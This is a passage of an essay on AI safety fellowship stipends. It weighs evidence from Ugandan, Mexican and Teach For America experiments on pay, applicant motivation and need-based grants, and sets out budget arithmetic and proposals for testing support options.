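Someone in the discussion described another organisation's policy, which seems a better guide. The organisation didn't want salary to be a major reason to work there, or a reason not to. For a fellowship, this would mean a stipend that covers ordinary costs, including for people with children, without competing with the best technology salaries.

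### Would higher pay attract people who only want the money?

Higher pay would probably attract some applicants who are less public-spirited. The Ugandan results support this worry and the Mexican results don't, but the two experiments measured motivation differently. The Mexican applicants filled in a questionnaire while applying for a job, when they had a reason to sound public-spirited. In Uganda, Deserranno observed behaviour instead. She asked the new promoters to make a private donation to a health charity, and those recruited with the high pay figure gave 55% less. The Ugandan evidence is more convincing on this point, although the job was less like a research fellowship than the Mexican one.

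Still, BRAC usually had only two or three applicants to choose from in each village. If the most committed woman didn't apply, it had no good replacement. A fellowship that accepts 30 of 1,000 applicants has 970 others to consider, and can reject people who only want the stipend if it can identify them.

Higher pay may not widen access if it attracts more applications than reviewers can assess carefully. Zurek reported in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that a few fellowships get thousands of applications per cohort, which leaves reviewers very little time for each. Even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well. Suppose a reviewer has 200 hours for 1,000 applications, or 12 minutes each. If a higher stipend brings in 500 more applications, that falls to eight minutes. Less time may well disadvantage people with unfamiliar degrees or unusual careers, whose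 applications take longer to understand.

In the Lightcone discussion, someone suggested firing anyone who turned out to care only about money. Another person thought this would come too late, because people with no interest in the mission tend to pursue their own power and cause infighting. That risk is greater with a permanent employee than with a fellow who leaves after twelve weeks. A fellowship can also pay its stipend monthly and require evidence of progress, which seems fairer than keeping everyone's pay low.

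### How many places would a higher stipend cost?

If a programme's budget is fixed, higher stipends leave money for fewer people. The number of places is:

**N = B ÷ (c + s)**

A programme with a budget of $1 million might spend $40,000 a place on staff, mentors, housing, office space and computing. A stipend of $15,000 would bring the cost of each place to $55,000, so the programme could afford 18 places. A stipend of $20,000 would bring it to $60,000, and the programme could afford 16.

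The assumed $40,000 is reasonable for a well-equipped programme. A technical fellow at MATS who used her full computing allowance for twelve weeks would cost about $44,000 in computing alone.

When other costs are high, raising the stipend has a fairly small effect on the number of places. The share of places lost, before rounding to whole people, is the rise divided by the new total cost per place, so a $5,000 rise that brings the total to $60,000 cuts places by about 8%. On a budget of $1 million, an online programme that spends $2,000 on each participant and pays no stipend could afford 500 people. Paying each of them $5,000 would cut that to 142, a loss of more than 70%. This helps to explain why cheap programmes such as AI Safety Camp have found it hard to introduce stipends, while MATS and Anthropic have been able to raise theirs.

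Offering 16 better-paid places instead of 18 widens access only if more of them go to people with little savings. If two of the 18 fellows have little savings, the programme would need at least three such fellows among the 16. It would still train two fewer people overall, and a funder who thinks that advanced AI is an urgent danger may reasonably care more about the total number trained.

A cheaper option in this example is to keep all 18 places and give $5,000 each to the two fellows who need it most. The programme can do this because 18 places at $55,000 cost $990,000, which leaves $10,000.

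### When mentors are the limit

Experienced supervisors are scarce, so the formula may often be wrong to assume that money decides how many places a programme can offer. Higher stipends for fellows don't increase the supply of research managers, who are particularly hard to find according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*.

But a shortage of mentors also weakens the objection about the budget. Suppose the programme with $1 million has enough mentors for only 12 fellows, who cost $660,000 in total at the lower stipend. Raising the stipend to $20,000 would add $60,000 without reducing the number of places. The budget would cover stipends of up to about $43,000 for all 12 fellows.

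A programme considering higher pay for newcomers would have to ask whether that is the best use of the money. If hiring a research manager at $100,000 allowed it to take on four more fellows, it could support 16 people on the original stipend for $980,000, including the manager's pay. Zurek thinks a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, so managers may be easier to train than senior scientists. More places would widen access only if some went to people who now miss out.

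Zurek also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. For policy fellowships, she suggests this may be because too few applicants meet the basic requirements. If some capable people are not applying because they can't afford to come, helping them would fill empty places without displacing anyone. If the missing applicants lack skills or haven't heard of the programme, a higher stipend will help less than training or better publicity.

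### Who should get the extra money?

A programme with 18 fellows could spend extra money in several ways. The costs below assume an interest rate of 3% a year and exclude staff time.

| Option | Who gains most | Cost | What fellows must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 more for everyone | All fellows, whether or not they need it | $90,000 | Nothing |
| $5,000 more for the two neediest | Fellows with little savings or large debts | $10,000 | Savings, income, debts, dependants and perhaps family support |
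| $5,000 of the normal stipend two months early, for everyone | Fellows who can't cover the cost of moving | About $450 in interest | Nothing |
| $5,000 interest-free loans for four fellows | Fellows who can't borrow cheaply elsewhere | About $750 in interest, plus any unpaid loans | Little, if anyone can borrow |
| $400 a week towards childcare for two parents | Parents of young children | $9,600 over twelve weeks | That they have children, and what care costs |

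A higher stipend for everyone is the simplest option. Applicants can see it before they apply, and nobody has to prove they are poor. It also helps with opportunity cost, which a loan doesn't. But much of the money goes to people who would have come anyway.

Results from Teach For America (TFA) show that extra grants cost far less per additional recruit when only the neediest applicants are offered them. Out of 100 applicants in the neediest tenth, 61 would have joined on the ordinary offer, and about 11 more joined when offered an extra $600. Because only people who start teaching keep the grant, TFA would pay the extra $600 to about 72 people, or roughly $3,800 per additional teacher. If TFA also offered it to the 900 better-off applicants, about three-quarters of whom joined anyway, the cost per additional teacher would rise to about $39,000. The difference would be smaller at a fellowship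 where more than a tenth of fellows were short of money.

Need-based supplements are therefore much better value, but somebody has to decide who needs them. TFA estimates what each recruit's move will cost and subtracts what the recruit can contribute. It asks recruits for pay slips, parts of their tax returns, details of dependants, and bank and debt records. It also considers how much their parents paid towards their education. Most recruits apply for this help after accepting their place, which should reassure anyone who fears that debts will count against them.

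TFA's formula never offered more than the estimated cost of the move, a flaw that other programmes could avoid. A recruit with no savings and a $5,000 move got $5,000, even if she also had credit card debt and needed more. The recruits limited by this cap were almost exactly the tenth whose decisions changed when Coffman and colleagues offered them extra money.

A fellowship with applicants from 20 countries would struggle to check all their tax returns. It could instead ask fellows whether they needed the supplement to take part. Some would exaggerate, but if eight fellows claimed it when only two needed it, the supplement would cost $40,000, less than half as much as a general rise. The programme should also advertise the supplement before people apply, because people who think they can't afford to take part won't apply, and so won't hear about an offer made only to successful applicants.

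Paying part of the stipend early is cheaper still and requires no disclosure. A fellowship could protect itself against dropouts by copying TFA, which requires recruits to repay their grants in full if they aren't teaching on 1 October. But an advance doesn't increase the total stipend, so a fellow who gets $5,000 two months early has $5,000 less later, when she may be looking for a job.

Loans spread the cost over a longer time. Coffman and colleagues calculate that lending to the neediest recruits would cost Teach For America (TFA) $186 in interest for each additional teacher if everyone repaid on schedule. TFA would lend about $4,900 per additional teacher, so if borrowers failed to repay a tenth of the money, the cost would rise by about $490. Even then, loans would be far cheaper than grants.

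TFA's repayment terms would be risky for AI safety fellows, though. Its recruits repay in 18 monthly instalments, starting six months into a two-year job. On those terms, a fellow who borrowed $5,000 for a twelve-week placement would owe $278 a month starting about three months after the placement ended, even if she had not found work. A fairer loan would let her wait until her income passed a set threshold, and would cancel the debt if it never did. The programme would lose more money, but cautious people would be more willing to borrow.

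Childcare support helps fewer people than a higher stipend, but it solves a problem that a modest rise in the stipend may not. At $400 a week, twelve weeks of childcare costs $4,800, which would use up almost all of a $5,000 rise. Parents would also need to find a nursery or childminder willing to take a child for three months, so they need an early admissions decision as well as the money. Programmes should ask about children only after choosing their fellows, because reviewers might otherwise assume that parents will be less available.

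### Testing these ideas in AI safety

Some AI safety organisations, including CEEALAR and GovAI, already adjust their support to people's circumstances. These policies are sensible, but they aren't evidence of how many people would have stayed away without the help.

Fellowships could copy the TFA experiment by offering an extra $1,000 to a random half of their neediest successful applicants and comparing how many in each half took up their places. A single programme would have too few applicants for this. Even with all programmes combined, if a tenth of the 2,000 or more technical fellows expected this year were short of money, each half would have about 100 people, which could easily be too few to detect an effect as large as TFA's. Pooling two years of results would give a much clearer answer.

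Even this test would leave out people who never apply. To reach them, programmes could borrow the method from Mexico and Uganda, advertising a need-based supplement at randomly chosen universities and running the same advertisement without the supplement at the others. If more first-generation students applied and won places from the universities where the supplement was advertised, it would have widened access. If it attracted only more applicants with plenty of savings, the programmes could spend the money on something else.
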